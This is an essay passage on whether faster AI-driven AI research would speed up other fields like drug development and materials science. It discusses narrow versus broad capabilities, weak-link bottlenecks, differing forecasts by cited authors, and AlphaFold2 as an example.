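Even a large speed-up in AI research might not spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own improvement. It could become extremely good at writing code and making training more efficient, because a computer can score those results quickly, while improving much more slowly at judging whether a drug is safe.

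In biology, feedback is slower and more expensive, and the same experiment can give different results on different days. Researchers developing a new material have to make samples, see how they hold up in use and find a supplier for the ingredients. Chan and colleagues accept that, for reasons like these, even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much.

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, two of them spent thinking and ten testing. AI that thought infinitely fast would save two years, making development 1.2 times as fast. Making the AI ten times better at thinking would save more time only if it shortened the testing. Amodei expects AI to do that, while Frey, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delays to remain.

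MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take a view closer to Amodei's. They think AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI thinking grows more than 500 times as fast as human thinking. Once AI does about as much thinking as humans, research effort would start growing at AI's rate. But adding human and AI thinking together assumes that AI thinking can replace any kind of research work, which is not true in the weak-link models. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up more than drug development and particle physics.

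AI has already brought some gains in biology. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its parts. Determining a shape could previously take months or years of laboratory work. A 2026 study that Bazzichi and colleagues cite found that after AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased more on proteins whose shapes had been unknown than on those whose shapes were already known. The system helped by replacing a slow experiment, which was possible because biologists had spent decades determining the shapes of other proteins and publishing them for anyone to use. Few other parts of medicine have such a large and reliable collection of past results.
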